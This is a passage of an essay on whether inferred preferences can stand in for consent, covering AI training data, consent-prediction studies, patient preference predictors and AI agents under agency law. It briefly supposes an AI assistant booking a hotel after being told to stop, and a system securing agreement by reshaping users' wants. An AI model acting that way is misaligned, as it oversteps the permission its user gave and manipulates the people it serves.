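The same method can test whether the blogger's posts show that she doesn't mind developers training on them. Say there were 1,000 people like her in 2012, of whom 500 would mind and 500 wouldn't. None of them has heard of AI training, so it can't affect how much they value posting. If 95% of each group posts, 475 posters would mind and 475 wouldn't, so knowing that she posted doesn't change the odds that she would mind. If only 100 of the 1,000 wouldn't mind, they would also be a tenth of the posters. Further posts don't change the odds either, since each one is equally likely whether or not she would mind.

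A defender could reply that the two groups weren't equally likely to post. People who are relaxed about strangers seeing their pictures may also be more relaxed about AI, in which case posting would be some evidence that she doesn't mind. This may well be true, but the posts don't show it. Testing it would require a survey comparing the views on AI training of people who post and people who don't.

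Suppose the 1,000 people are deciding whether to upload a photograph in 2026, and all have read the terms, which mention training. Not posting is worth 0 to everyone, while posting is worth 3 to those who don't mind training and 2 to those who do. With β at 1, 476 of those who don't mind will post, and so will 440 of those who do, because most people who mind a little still enjoy posting enough to do it. Knowing that someone posted therefore raises the probability that she doesn't mind only from 50% to 52%. If minding lowered the value of posting by 5 instead of 1, only 60 of those who mind would post, and the probability would rise to 89%. So posting under clear terms is fairly good evidence that someone doesn't object strongly, but very weak evidence that she doesn't object at all.

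### Constraint, habit and ignorance

To use the formula, one has to know what options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has listed the options, the learner may get them wrong and draw worse conclusions. Suppose the developer wrongly assumes that people in 2026 could also post while keeping their photographs out of training, and that this option is worth 3 to everyone. It would then take the blogger's post as a sign that she had passed up a way to refuse, and would put the probability that she doesn't mind at 65% instead of 52%, even though her behaviour is the same. A developer could similarly misread someone who stays on a platform because all her customers are there.

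Habit can also mislead a developer who counts each repeated choice as separate evidence. If the blogger uploads a hundred photographs under the 2026 terms and the developer treats each upload as a fresh decision, the small shifts in the odds multiply, and the odds that she doesn't mind reach about 2,500 to 1. But she may have thought about the terms only once, on the first day, and kept uploading out of habit, in which case the hundred uploads are little more evidence than one.

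Even people who see a request may not know enough to answer it as they would want to. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether phone apps could use things like their location, contacts or microphone. People refused only 55% of the requests that were plainly unnecessary for what the app was doing. Each participant had also written a short statement of their privacy preferences, which a language model used to make the same decisions. The researchers then showed participants some of the model's decisions and its reasons.

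In the 611 cases where the model and the person had disagreed about whether to allow access, people endorsed the model's decision 48.6% of the time. They did so 59.8% of the time where they had originally allowed access without limits, but only 27.3% of the time where they had refused access and the model had allowed it. Past permission therefore seems less reliable than past refusal. However, some participants may just have deferred to a confident explanation, and it is easy to agree with a warning when agreeing has no consequences.

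The standard model treats all such mistakes as random noise, but Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that many lean in one direction. In one well-known experiment, most people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Collecting more such answers makes a model more confident in the error. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. Even when the biased answer was chosen three times out of four in the training data, the resulting models preferred it less often than models trained in the ordinary way did.

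This works for questions that have a right answer, or at least a less biased one. But the blogger decides whether her photographs may go into a model, so there is nothing to check her answer against. A developer that discounted her refusal as a bias would be like a doctor who attributes a patient's refusal to anxiety because the doctor wants to treat her.

She may also still be finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They prove that if an observer knows only that her choices become nearly as good as possible on average, the observer can work out her favourite but has no guarantee of learning how much she values anything else. They get a better result if her choices follow the Boltzmann model and her own estimates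 become accurate over time, because she then still chooses the other options occasionally, and how often she chooses each one indicates how much she values it.

The first result matters for the blogger because she has always posted publicly. Her choices show that she likes this option best, but not how much worse it would have to get before she stopped. We would need to know that to tell whether she would still have posted if she had known about AI training.

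### Preferences as the target of alignment

Many researchers who want AI systems to act on human values use preferences as a substitute for those values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 82% let preferences stand in for values, while 79% never said what they meant by values. They searched for papers citing four influential ones, three of which are about training on human feedback or preferences, so the 82% figure is not surprising, but strikingly few of the papers explained the substitution.

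Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. People work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and a ranking of two options leaves out those reasons. A rating also usually measures something narrow, such as how well a chatbot followed its instructions, so a model of those ratings is unlikely to be a good guide elsewhere. When the blogger gives someone's picture of a heron five stars, she means that it is a good picture of a heron and expresses no view on whether a company should make more like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. For a general assistant, they would replace it with standards that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

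If people construct preferences as they choose, the blogger may have had no preference about AI training in 2012, in which case more evidence would not reveal one. One could still ask what she would have said if someone had explained it to her, but that question is about hypothetical consent and can't be answered from her posts about birds.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. A developer that measures only satisfaction can't tell a system that respects people's choices from one that gets their agreement by changing what they want. Suppose a platform fills the blogger's feed with generated pictures until she comes to like them. Her new taste is real, but it would be an odd justification for the platform's having used her photographs. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of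 their flaws, objects that even coherent preferences can badly damage a society. It calls for developers to set a minimum standard that no system may breach, whatever people prefer.

These objections to using preferences as the goal don't show that choices are bad evidence, and in one recent experiment choices were slightly better evidence than words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's decisions on 13 new pairs from their choices alone, and 71% from their instructions alone. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the instructions. However, the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, whereas using a photograph to train AI is very different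 from showing it to people.

### Whether learning someone's preferences needs permission

A greengrocer who remembers that a customer likes pears has learned her preference from her past choices, and she can hardly complain that he never asked permission. Preference learning wouldn't need anyone's permission if it were always like this, and some of it is fairly close. Someone who picks the better of two chatbot answers at a developer's request knowingly tells the developer what she likes. She can't object to the developer learning which answer she preferred, but she hasn't given it permission to use that information however it wants.

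The greengrocer learns only what anyone in his shop could notice. A company may combine years of purchases, searches and pauses over photographs, and infer things the customer has told nobody. *Can AI be Consentful?* observes that consent procedures typically tell people what data a company collects about them, but often not what new data it generates from it. Target's customers might have agreed to let the shop record their purchases without agreeing to let it work out who was pregnant.

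Drawing a conclusion about someone may not wrong them. A neighbour who notices that a woman has stopped drinking wine doesn't need her permission to guess that she is pregnant. But he would need a good reason to go through her receipts to check, and he shouldn't announce the result. A company that runs software over a customer's purchases to find out whether she is pregnant is more like a neighbour who goes through her receipts, because it deliberately uses her records to learn something she has chosen not to say.

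*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes a shop that predicts whether a woman named Alice is pregnant, using a model built entirely from other people's data. Those people may all have consented. Alice has no veto over what they share, and nobody needs her permission to discover that pregnant women tend to buy unscented lotion. But the shop also has to apply the model to Alice, and the other people's consent doesn't cover that.

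*Can AI be Consentful?* mentions differential privacy, which lets a company learn general patterns while limiting what the results reveal about any one person in the data. This protects the customers whose purchases were used to build the model, but not Alice, who was never in the data and is affected because the pattern fits her. How much permission preference learning needs therefore depends mostly on whether the developer is studying people in general or finding out about a particular person, and on how private the finding is.

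### Whether a known preference can be a permission

Even if a developer solved all these problems and knew for certain that the blogger would prefer her photographs to be in its model, it wouldn't follow that she had permitted it to use them. A woman who gives a mugger her watch instead of her wedding ring has revealed a preference between them, but she hasn't permitted him to take either. A preference ranks options, and someone can rank her options while objecting to having to choose between them.

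A person can want something to happen without giving anyone permission to do it. If a man wants a blue front door, a decorator who knows this still may not paint it while the man is out. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) quotes a description of consent as something that "transforms the specific relations between the consenter and consentee" about a clearly defined action. The man's taste in doors is not about the decorator and doesn't release the decorator from any obligation. A colleague who would gladly lend his book but wants people to ask first is a harder case, because he is willing to lend it to the very person who takes it.

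A blogger can want her pictures in an AI model and still keep her right to complain if a company takes them without asking. People who regard consent as a state of mind might disagree, but this is true even on their view if that state of mind is waiving a complaint.

People can also give permission for a use they don't want, as when a newcomer reads the 2026 terms, dislikes them and uploads a photograph anyway. On the figures above, her upload barely changes the probability that she minds. Her upload can therefore be good evidence that she has given permission but very poor evidence of what she wants.

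Ellis and Huang's experiment shows another way that an agent can predict a person's preferences without having permission to act on them. Participants also had to choose which of two agents would act for them, the one that had seen their choices or the one that had read their instructions. They picked the agent that predicted them better no more often than chance. A woman who picked the agent with her instructions authorized that agent to decide for her. If the other agent would have matched her choices more closely, that may be a reason to tell her so, but it didn't give that agent authority to act for her.

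*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, similarly argues that predicting a patient's preferences doesn't support her sovereignty, because it doesn't help her form or express a decision.

### Predicting consent on Facebook

Some researchers have tried to predict permission directly from people's answers to earlier requests. For *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, Norval and Henderson (2019) recruited 100 adults in Britain who used social media for health purposes, and 67 finished the study. Each participant saw up to 100 items from their own Facebook profile, such as photographs, status updates, check-ins and liked pages. For each item, Norval and Henderson asked whether it would be appropriate to share it with a hypothetical audience, which was either researchers,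 clinicians, members of a medical support group or the general public.

The participants made 4,660 decisions and said yes in 2,474 of them, or 53.1%. They sometimes said no for reasons other than privacy. When they withheld something from researchers, they ticked "personal" as a reason about a third of the time and "uninteresting" almost as often. A researcher might have persuaded some of these people by explaining why dull posts are useful.

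Facebook supplied the visibility settings for only some kinds of item, and 15.4% of those items were public. Participants thought it inappropriate to share 41.2% of the public items with the audience named, and 35.7% when the audience was researchers. Making something public therefore didn't mean that its owner approved of every further use. The setting also seems to reveal little about the owner's wishes, because participants said yes to sharing 58.8% of the public items and 53.1% of items overall. This difference is small, though the two groups contained different kinds of material.

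Norval and Henderson then trained several models to predict the answers. They took a fifth of each person's answers and calculated how often that person had said yes, both overall and to each audience. These rates were by far the most useful information. A statistical model that used only the kind of item, the audience, the time of posting and facts about the person explained very little, and adding the rates raised a standard measure of fit from 0.061 to 0.286. So the predictions relied mainly on people's answers to the same question, whether something may be shared, but the blogger has never answered such a question about AI.

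For the final test, they imagined a databank whose users want as few unwanted disclosures as possible, so they chose a cautious model that shared an item only when it was very confident. They tried it on 12 participants whose answers had not been used to build it. The model refused 97.0% of the requests that the participants would have refused, but approved only 32.7% of those they would have granted. Its overall accuracy was 65.3%.

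A 97% success rate at refusing sounds safe, but how far one can trust the model's approvals also depends on how many people are willing. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests with the same error rates:

| | 53.1% willing | 10% willing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests people would grant | 5,310 | 1,000 |
| Of these, shared | 1,736 | 327 |
| Requests people would refuse | 4,690 | 9,000 |
| Of these, shared wrongly | 141 | 270 |
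| Total shared | 1,877 | 597 |
| Proportion of shared items shared wrongly | 7.5% | 45% |

At the study's level of willingness, about one in thirteen shared items is shared by mistake. If only 10% are willing, this rises to nearly one in two, even though the model is no worse at refusing. Ten per cent is plausible for an unpopular use, since only about a fifth of the 252 artists surveyed would have donated their work freely. The real error rates could also be quite different for another group of people or another kind of request, and figures from 12 participants are unreliable anyway.

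Norval and Henderson acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The participants had all agreed to take part in research, so people who dislike having their data studied were probably missing. Of the 50 medical support groups they approached, 15 replied and only 9 were willing to pass on the invitation. Nearly 87% of the participants were women. The study took place at a single time, so it can't show whether people's willingness changes. One simplified model seemed to perform well, but it shared everything from the few people who had said yes to almost every request and nothing from anyone else, so a researcher using that data would have been studying a very unusual group.

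Treating the answers as consent is also a problem because participants said whether sharing would be appropriate, and nothing was going to be shared with those audiences. Someone can think it appropriate for a clinician to see her check-ins and still expect the clinician to ask first.

Later studies report better predictions in some settings. The language model in Groschupp and colleagues' study matched people's decisions 70.4% of the time when it had their privacy statements and 66.5% when it didn't, but the effect varied widely between people. Including the statement raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, reached 85.1% accuracy by combining a person's earlier permissions with those of similar people.

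Norval and Henderson's main ethical conclusion is that nobody should use consent prediction without the person's prior knowledge and informed permission. Better accuracy would not change this. In the databank they imagine, people opt in, answer some sample questions and then let the system decide about each item. Its predictions have authority because people expressly agreed to them in advance, just as a board member's silence counts as consent if he agreed to that when he joined. A user who knew about the error rate when she opted in has accepted some risk of mistakes. A developer that predicts the blogger's answer without having asked her anything has no such agreement to rely on.

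Instead of presuming consent, a databank could ask the person whenever the model predicts that she will say yes. If people were as willing as they were in the study, the databank would send 1,877 questions instead of 10,000, and about 1,736 of the answers would be yes. But it would not ask about another 3,574 requests that people would have granted, because the model would have predicted that they would refuse.

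## Deciding for people who cannot be asked

A databank that is unsure whether someone would consent can write to ask her, but a hospital often can't ask its patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when an important decision about their treatment arose. Someone else then has to decide, and delay may kill the patient, so if presuming consent is ever justified, it should be justified in these cases.

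*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has a cardiac arrest at home and suffers severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

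### Substituted judgment

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of standards for such decisions. The people deciding for S should first follow what she said she wanted, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people set out the treatment they would accept if they lost capacity. If she left no instructions, they should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided. They should decide by what is best for her only if they know nothing about her preferences or values.

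*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. The moral claim is plausible for much the same reason that Enoch's unconscious Christian Scientist has a complaint if doctors give her blood. But people often get the factual question wrong.

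*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies that measured how often surrogates (the relatives or others who would decide for a patient) correctly guess what the patient would want. Researchers asked patients about imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Over 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median of 71% agreement. One study in that review, of 50 pairs, did find that prior discussion was associated with much better guesses.

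Families also tend to overestimate how well they know a relative's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 people in Switzerland believed about their partners' wishes for medical treatment with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation.

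### Predicting from other people, or from the patient's own records

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a crude rule about people in general could predict a patient's wishes as well as a surrogate, such as a relative. Their rule, based on American survey results, was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are probably too high because many of these scenarios were easy.

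In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP). They proposed surveying many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations, then using the results to estimate what a similar patient would choose. Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler saw three possible roles for the estimate. It could only inform the discussion between doctors and family, settle the matter unless the family objected, or settle the matter unless there were compelling reasons to think the estimate conflicted with the patient's values.

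Suppose the PPP showed that most women in their twenties would refuse artificial feeding in S's condition. Critics object that this is a fact about other women, and that S may have had her own reasons for wanting something else. To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4). Developers would fine-tune a large language model (train it further) on material by or about one patient. For S, this could include her medical records, emails, blog posts, purchases and past answers to questions about treatment. Doctors could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much say she would want her family to have.

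### The Swiss prototype

Nobody had finished and tested a P4 of this kind when the proposal's defenders replied to their critics in April 2026. The closest thing to one is a prototype that Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a European survey of older adults, and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best average accuracy was 70.6%.

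This is a fairly small improvement on making no individual prediction at all. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2% of a different selection of people from the same survey wanted resuscitation. Someone who guessed yes for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time. The comparison with partners also depends on how one counts partners who say they don't know. When the 667 Swiss respondents were asked whether their partners would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong, and the remaining tenth said they had no idea. Saying so is useful because doctors then know to look elsewhere for evidence of what the patient would want.

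A more serious problem is that most participants misunderstood what they were being offered. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds survive resuscitation outside a hospital. Only 9.3% of the people surveyed correctly put the chance at 25% or less, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse. A model trained on these answers may accurately predict what an uninformed patient would say, but S's family presumably wants to know what she would have decided after a doctor had explained her chances. According to a BMJ blog post, a group that set out to build a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital struggled with a similar choice between predicting the instruction in a patient's file and predicting the one the patient would have wanted there.

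### What a two-hour interview adds

Better data about the individual might help. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. These are the results, from a revised version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5:

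| Method | Survey answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Debates about the P4 often cite an earlier version of this study for a figure of about 85%. That figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency over two weeks, not the share of answers the simulations got right. In the revised version, the same calculation gives 87% for the interview-based simulations (69.4 ÷ 79.5), although nearly a third of their answers were wrong. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains the 85% correctly at one point but treats it as plain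 accuracy elsewhere. It rightly suggests that a medical version reaching 85% would do much better than most surrogates, but nobody has come close to that accuracy.

The interviews clearly reveal something about individuals, but they didn't improve predictions of how people played five economic games for real money. Assuming that everyone would make the average choice worked about as well. It's unclear whether refusing a ventilator is more like answering a survey or playing for money, and nobody has tested these simulations on medical decisions.

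### Whether a correct guess is enough

Starke and Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss prototype, had earlier argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires grasping the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which a P4 couldn't do. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether Grandpa would accept treatment in a coma is helpful even without knowing why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to examine, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition.

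The first reply seems right as far as it goes, since S's husband can respect her wishes without understanding her reasons. The second is less convincing, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction. If the email exists, it would be valuable, but the family should then read it themselves.

Even a perfect prediction isn't a decision by the patient. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", since signing one exercises a normative power. Earp and colleagues accept that a directive is better than a prediction. S didn't sign one, so her family can only choose between better and worse evidence of what she would have wanted.

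There is also some doubt about whether the evidence should be used to predict what a patient would choose. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Ben Schwan, that a P4 should instead identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it out of fear of needles. This is close to Enoch's view. It makes the P4 harder to build, because developers can check predictions against what people say they would choose but have no list of their deeper values.

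### Performed selves and missing answers

Several critics point out that people perform on social media, so a P4 trained on posts might learn the version of S that she wanted her friends to see. Earp and colleagues answer that developers could use other sources, such as structured interviews. They add that people also perform when they plan their medical care, for instance by playing up their religious or family values, and they cite evidence that some people are more candid online than in person.

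*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) gives an example in which even private messages mislead. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin. She recently told a close friend that she doubts this, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A P4 trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the old view, since she has expressed it most often. Her family would make the same mistake if doctors asked them, so the problem is not specific to the P4, and doctors have a reason to ask her friend.

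The critics' worry about checking accuracy is harder to answer. If S dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a researcher developing such models at a Seattle hospital can verify them only when patients survive and can later confirm the choice. This check would leave out everyone who refused treatment and died. People who are glad to be alive may also approve of whatever saved them.

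Earp and colleagues reply that these difficulties affect every way of deciding for such patients, including asking a spouse. They propose testing surrogates and predictors on the same hypothetical questions, and studying people who are about to lose capacity. This is a fair way to find out which method is better, but it can't show how often either would be right in actual treatment decisions. A hospital that tells families a model is "70% accurate" should explain that the figure comes from questionnaires.

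### Retrieving instead of predicting

Marchegiani's main argument is that the P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family could read it themselves, along with its date and context. If the records contain no such evidence, the P4 relies on patterns learned from other people, as the PPP does, though its prediction appears to be based on the patient herself.

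Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's records and show the family what the patient wrote. For Alice, it might return an email saying that living on machines is "not living" and a message about not wanting to leave her children, each with a date and a link to the original. This is an improvement when such statements exist. The main drawback is privacy, since searching a patient's messages could reveal an affair to her husband. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality might review the results first.

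The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because evidence can help predict a decision without stating it. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. In one of their examples, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Marchegiani could reply that this inference relies on what students in general are like, but that objection would disqualify a husband as well as the P4. When he says that S hated depending on anyone, and so would hate this, he is relying on what people in general are like.

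She is also right that a model can default to the typical answer without anyone noticing. Park and colleagues tested for this with 200 participants. Simulations based on demographic facts matched a generic simulation, one based on no particular person, 75% of the time and the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So individual data can make a model's answers reflect the individual, though two hours of answers to a careful interviewer are likely to be much more informative than a decade of shopping records and holiday photographs. For the half of the questions on which the interviews gave no help, a well-designed predictor would indicate that it lacked the evidence to predict an answer.

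### Agreeing to be predicted

People could settle some of this in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that an advance directive could ask whether a person would rather have a surrogate or a statistical predictor decide for her. If she chooses the predictor, doctors who follow it have her express consent, just as those using the imagined databank would have the express consent of people who had opted in.

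Such an agreement needs limits. S might have allowed the use of her medical records but not her emails, or wanted the prediction to advise her husband without binding him. She would also need to know roughly how often the predictor is wrong, because many people might prefer that a loving husband decide, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using predictors, but they wanted to decide how to use them. If S had clearly said that the prediction should prevail, her husband's wish to keep control would be a poor reason to ignore her.

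It may be better to make the predictions while the patient can still correct them. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could fill in a draft directive for the patient to edit and approve. Once she approves it, the directive records her own decision. She might approve it carelessly, as people accept terms of service, so her doctor should go through the important answers with her.

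However, most people never complete a directive, and many of them wouldn't get round to this either. There is also little practical experience with such predictors. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) notes that no hospital had adopted one 18 years after they were first proposed. For someone like S, who agreed to nothing, a prediction can still be useful evidence, provided those responsible for her permit the use of her records. Somebody has to decide whether to continue the feeding in any case, so they don't need to pretend that the prediction is her consent.

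### When the use serves someone else

Surrogates seem to predict patients' choices even less accurately when the decision mainly benefits other people. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study in which surrogates correctly predicted whether a patient would take part in research only a little over half the time. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered an imagined stroke. Almost everyone wanted the standard clot-dissolving drug, so the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But for an ordinary randomised trial, 27 surrogates would have enrolled the patient, and 18 of those patients would have refused. For a trial whose design changes as results come in, 100 surrogates would have enrolled the patient, and 43 of them were wrong.

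A stroke trial may also benefit the patient, and treatment can't wait until the patient is able to consent. But if a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on the scans of a man who will be unconscious for a week, it can ask him when he wakes up. His wife may be sure he would agree, and she may be right, but the hospital doesn't need to rely on her guess.

The dead will never wake up, so the reason for not guessing has to be different. Developers can now use dead people's photographs, recordings and writing to make digital replicas that can appear in new videos or hold conversations. OpenAI's video app Sora let users generate videos of historical figures, including Martin Luther King Jr. In October 2025, after some users made demeaning videos of him, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of other public figures could ask for those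 figures to be left out.

OpenAI was in effect applying an opt-out rule that left it to the heirs to object. The estate's earlier silence could hardly have been King's consent. The estate's approval of the videos might have settled who had the legal right to object, but it would still have been the estate's permission rather than his. This rule would not protect the many people who die without an estate that monitors the internet.

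We could try to apply substituted judgment to the dead. Suppose the photo blogger dies, and her sister wants to use her captions and emails to build a chatbot that talks the way she did. Building it would go against the blogger's commitments if she would have found the idea repellent, but not if she would have been delighted. Her sister is probably the best judge of how she would have felt, but she also misses her and wants the chatbot, so she has a motive to believe the blogger would have approved.

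The bigger difference from the hospital is that failing to act is less serious here. Suppose 1,000 patients are unconscious and 700 of them would want a certain treatment, but nobody can tell which. Treating everyone goes against the wishes of 300 people, and treating no one goes against the wishes of 700. Either choice goes against some patients' wishes, so it makes sense to follow the best available prediction. Now suppose 700 of 1,000 dead people would have liked an AI replica of themselves. Making one of everybody uses 300 people's faces and voices in a way they would have rejected. Making none disappoints some relatives and means that 700 people don't get something they might have enjoyed the thought of, but it doesn't use anyone for a purpose they would have refused. Making replicas therefore requires a more reliable prediction than treating patients does.

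Organ donation is in between, because the donor is dead but the organs will be useless within hours or days. That urgency is a strong reason to act on an uncertain guess about what the donor wanted. Some philosophers think that nobody can wrong the dead, in which case AI replicas of them don't need their consent. But most living people care what others will do with their bodies and names after they die, and a rule that ignored their wishes would give them good reason to worry.

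A replica also says things the person never said. Marchegiani warns that a P4 that begged to be kept alive in a patient's own voice would distress her family and make a guess sound like testimony. A hospital can avoid this by having the model give its prediction in neutral language. The blogger's sister can't, because she wants the voice. She could instead keep the letters and photographs, which the blogger wrote and took herself. If the blogger had wanted to leave her sister more, she could have recorded her voice and said who might use it and for what.

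## AI agents acting for people who can be asked

Suppose the photo blogger is alive in Boston and wants to go to a bird festival in Lisbon. She tells an AI assistant, which can read her email and use her credit card, to book her a return flight for under $600. She has expressly consented to the booking, and she is at her desk to answer questions. But the booking may take dozens of small steps, and if the assistant asks about every one, she might as well book the flight herself.

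A user hasn't told her AI assistant whether it may give her passport number to a booking site, buy a nonrefundable fare, or reply to a friend in Lisbon who emailed to ask if she is coming. The assistant has years of her emails and purchases to go by.

### How one permission carries others

Employers have the same problem with human assistants, and the law of agency deals with it. An agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. The agent's express authority covers what the principal told him to do. According to a textbook from Lumen Learning, if agents had only this authority, principals could not use them efficiently, because describing the job in enough detail would take too much effort.

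An agent has implied authority to do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) takes this test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Someone who has to drive a package across the country can buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Someone hired to buy rare books can sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but not one to which the seller has added an unrelated clause about how the buyer may sue him for bullying her at school.

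An agent's authority also depends partly on what the principal has let the agent do before. According to Quimbee's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a Kentucky church regularly hired Bill Hogan to paint its building and routinely let him bring in his brother Sam to help. In 1986 an elder hired Bill again, and neither of them mentioned a helper. Bill brought in Sam, who was injured and claimed compensation from the church. The court held that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam. Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* describes the agent's earlier work for the principal as major evidence of such authority.

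This is close to the silence in Simmons's boardroom, since the church knew about Sam and could easily have told Bill to stop. Courts have sometimes accepted weaker evidence of knowledge. Hall Approved's *Schlick v. Berg* describes a case in which a railroad employee had long had someone help him with his work. The only sign that the railroad's officers knew was how long this had gone on without an objection, and the court thought that could be enough. The same sign would be weak evidence that a user knew what an AI assistant was doing, since the assistant can do something in the background for months without the user noticing.

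Bill had authority to hire because the church had accepted the hiring he did before. If the elders had hired Sam themselves every year, that would have shown that they liked Sam's work, but not that Bill could do the hiring. The blogger has agreed every time the local newspaper has asked to reprint a photograph. If she answered those emails herself, her record helps an assistant predict her next answer but doesn't authorize it to answer for her. If the assistant answered the last five, and she read its replies and was content with them, it has a good case for answering the sixth.

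### Acts that bind her without her consent

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's act can bind a principal who never authorised it if an outsider reasonably believed that she had, and that belief is traceable to something she said or did. Suppose the blogger tells a hotel that her assistant handles her bookings, then privately tells the assistant to stop. If the assistant books a room anyway, the hotel can probably hold her to the booking. She didn't consent to it, but it would be unfair to make the hotel pay for a change of mind it didn't know about.

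A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The American Law Institute defines it as affirming someone's earlier act so that it takes effect as if done with actual authority. DeMott, in *Ratification*, calls the doctrine useful in practice and "somewhat ragged" in theory. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, on California law, adds that a principal can't ratify only the part of a transaction that she likes, so the blogger can't keep her seat and refuse to pay the fare.

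Ratification mainly settles who is bound by a deal, so it need not conflict with Gunderson's point that consent has to come before the act. The blogger can give up her complaint about an unauthorised booking, but the assistant still had no permission when it made the booking. The assistant also can't rely on her approval in advance by predicting that she will ratify, since that would be predicted consent again.

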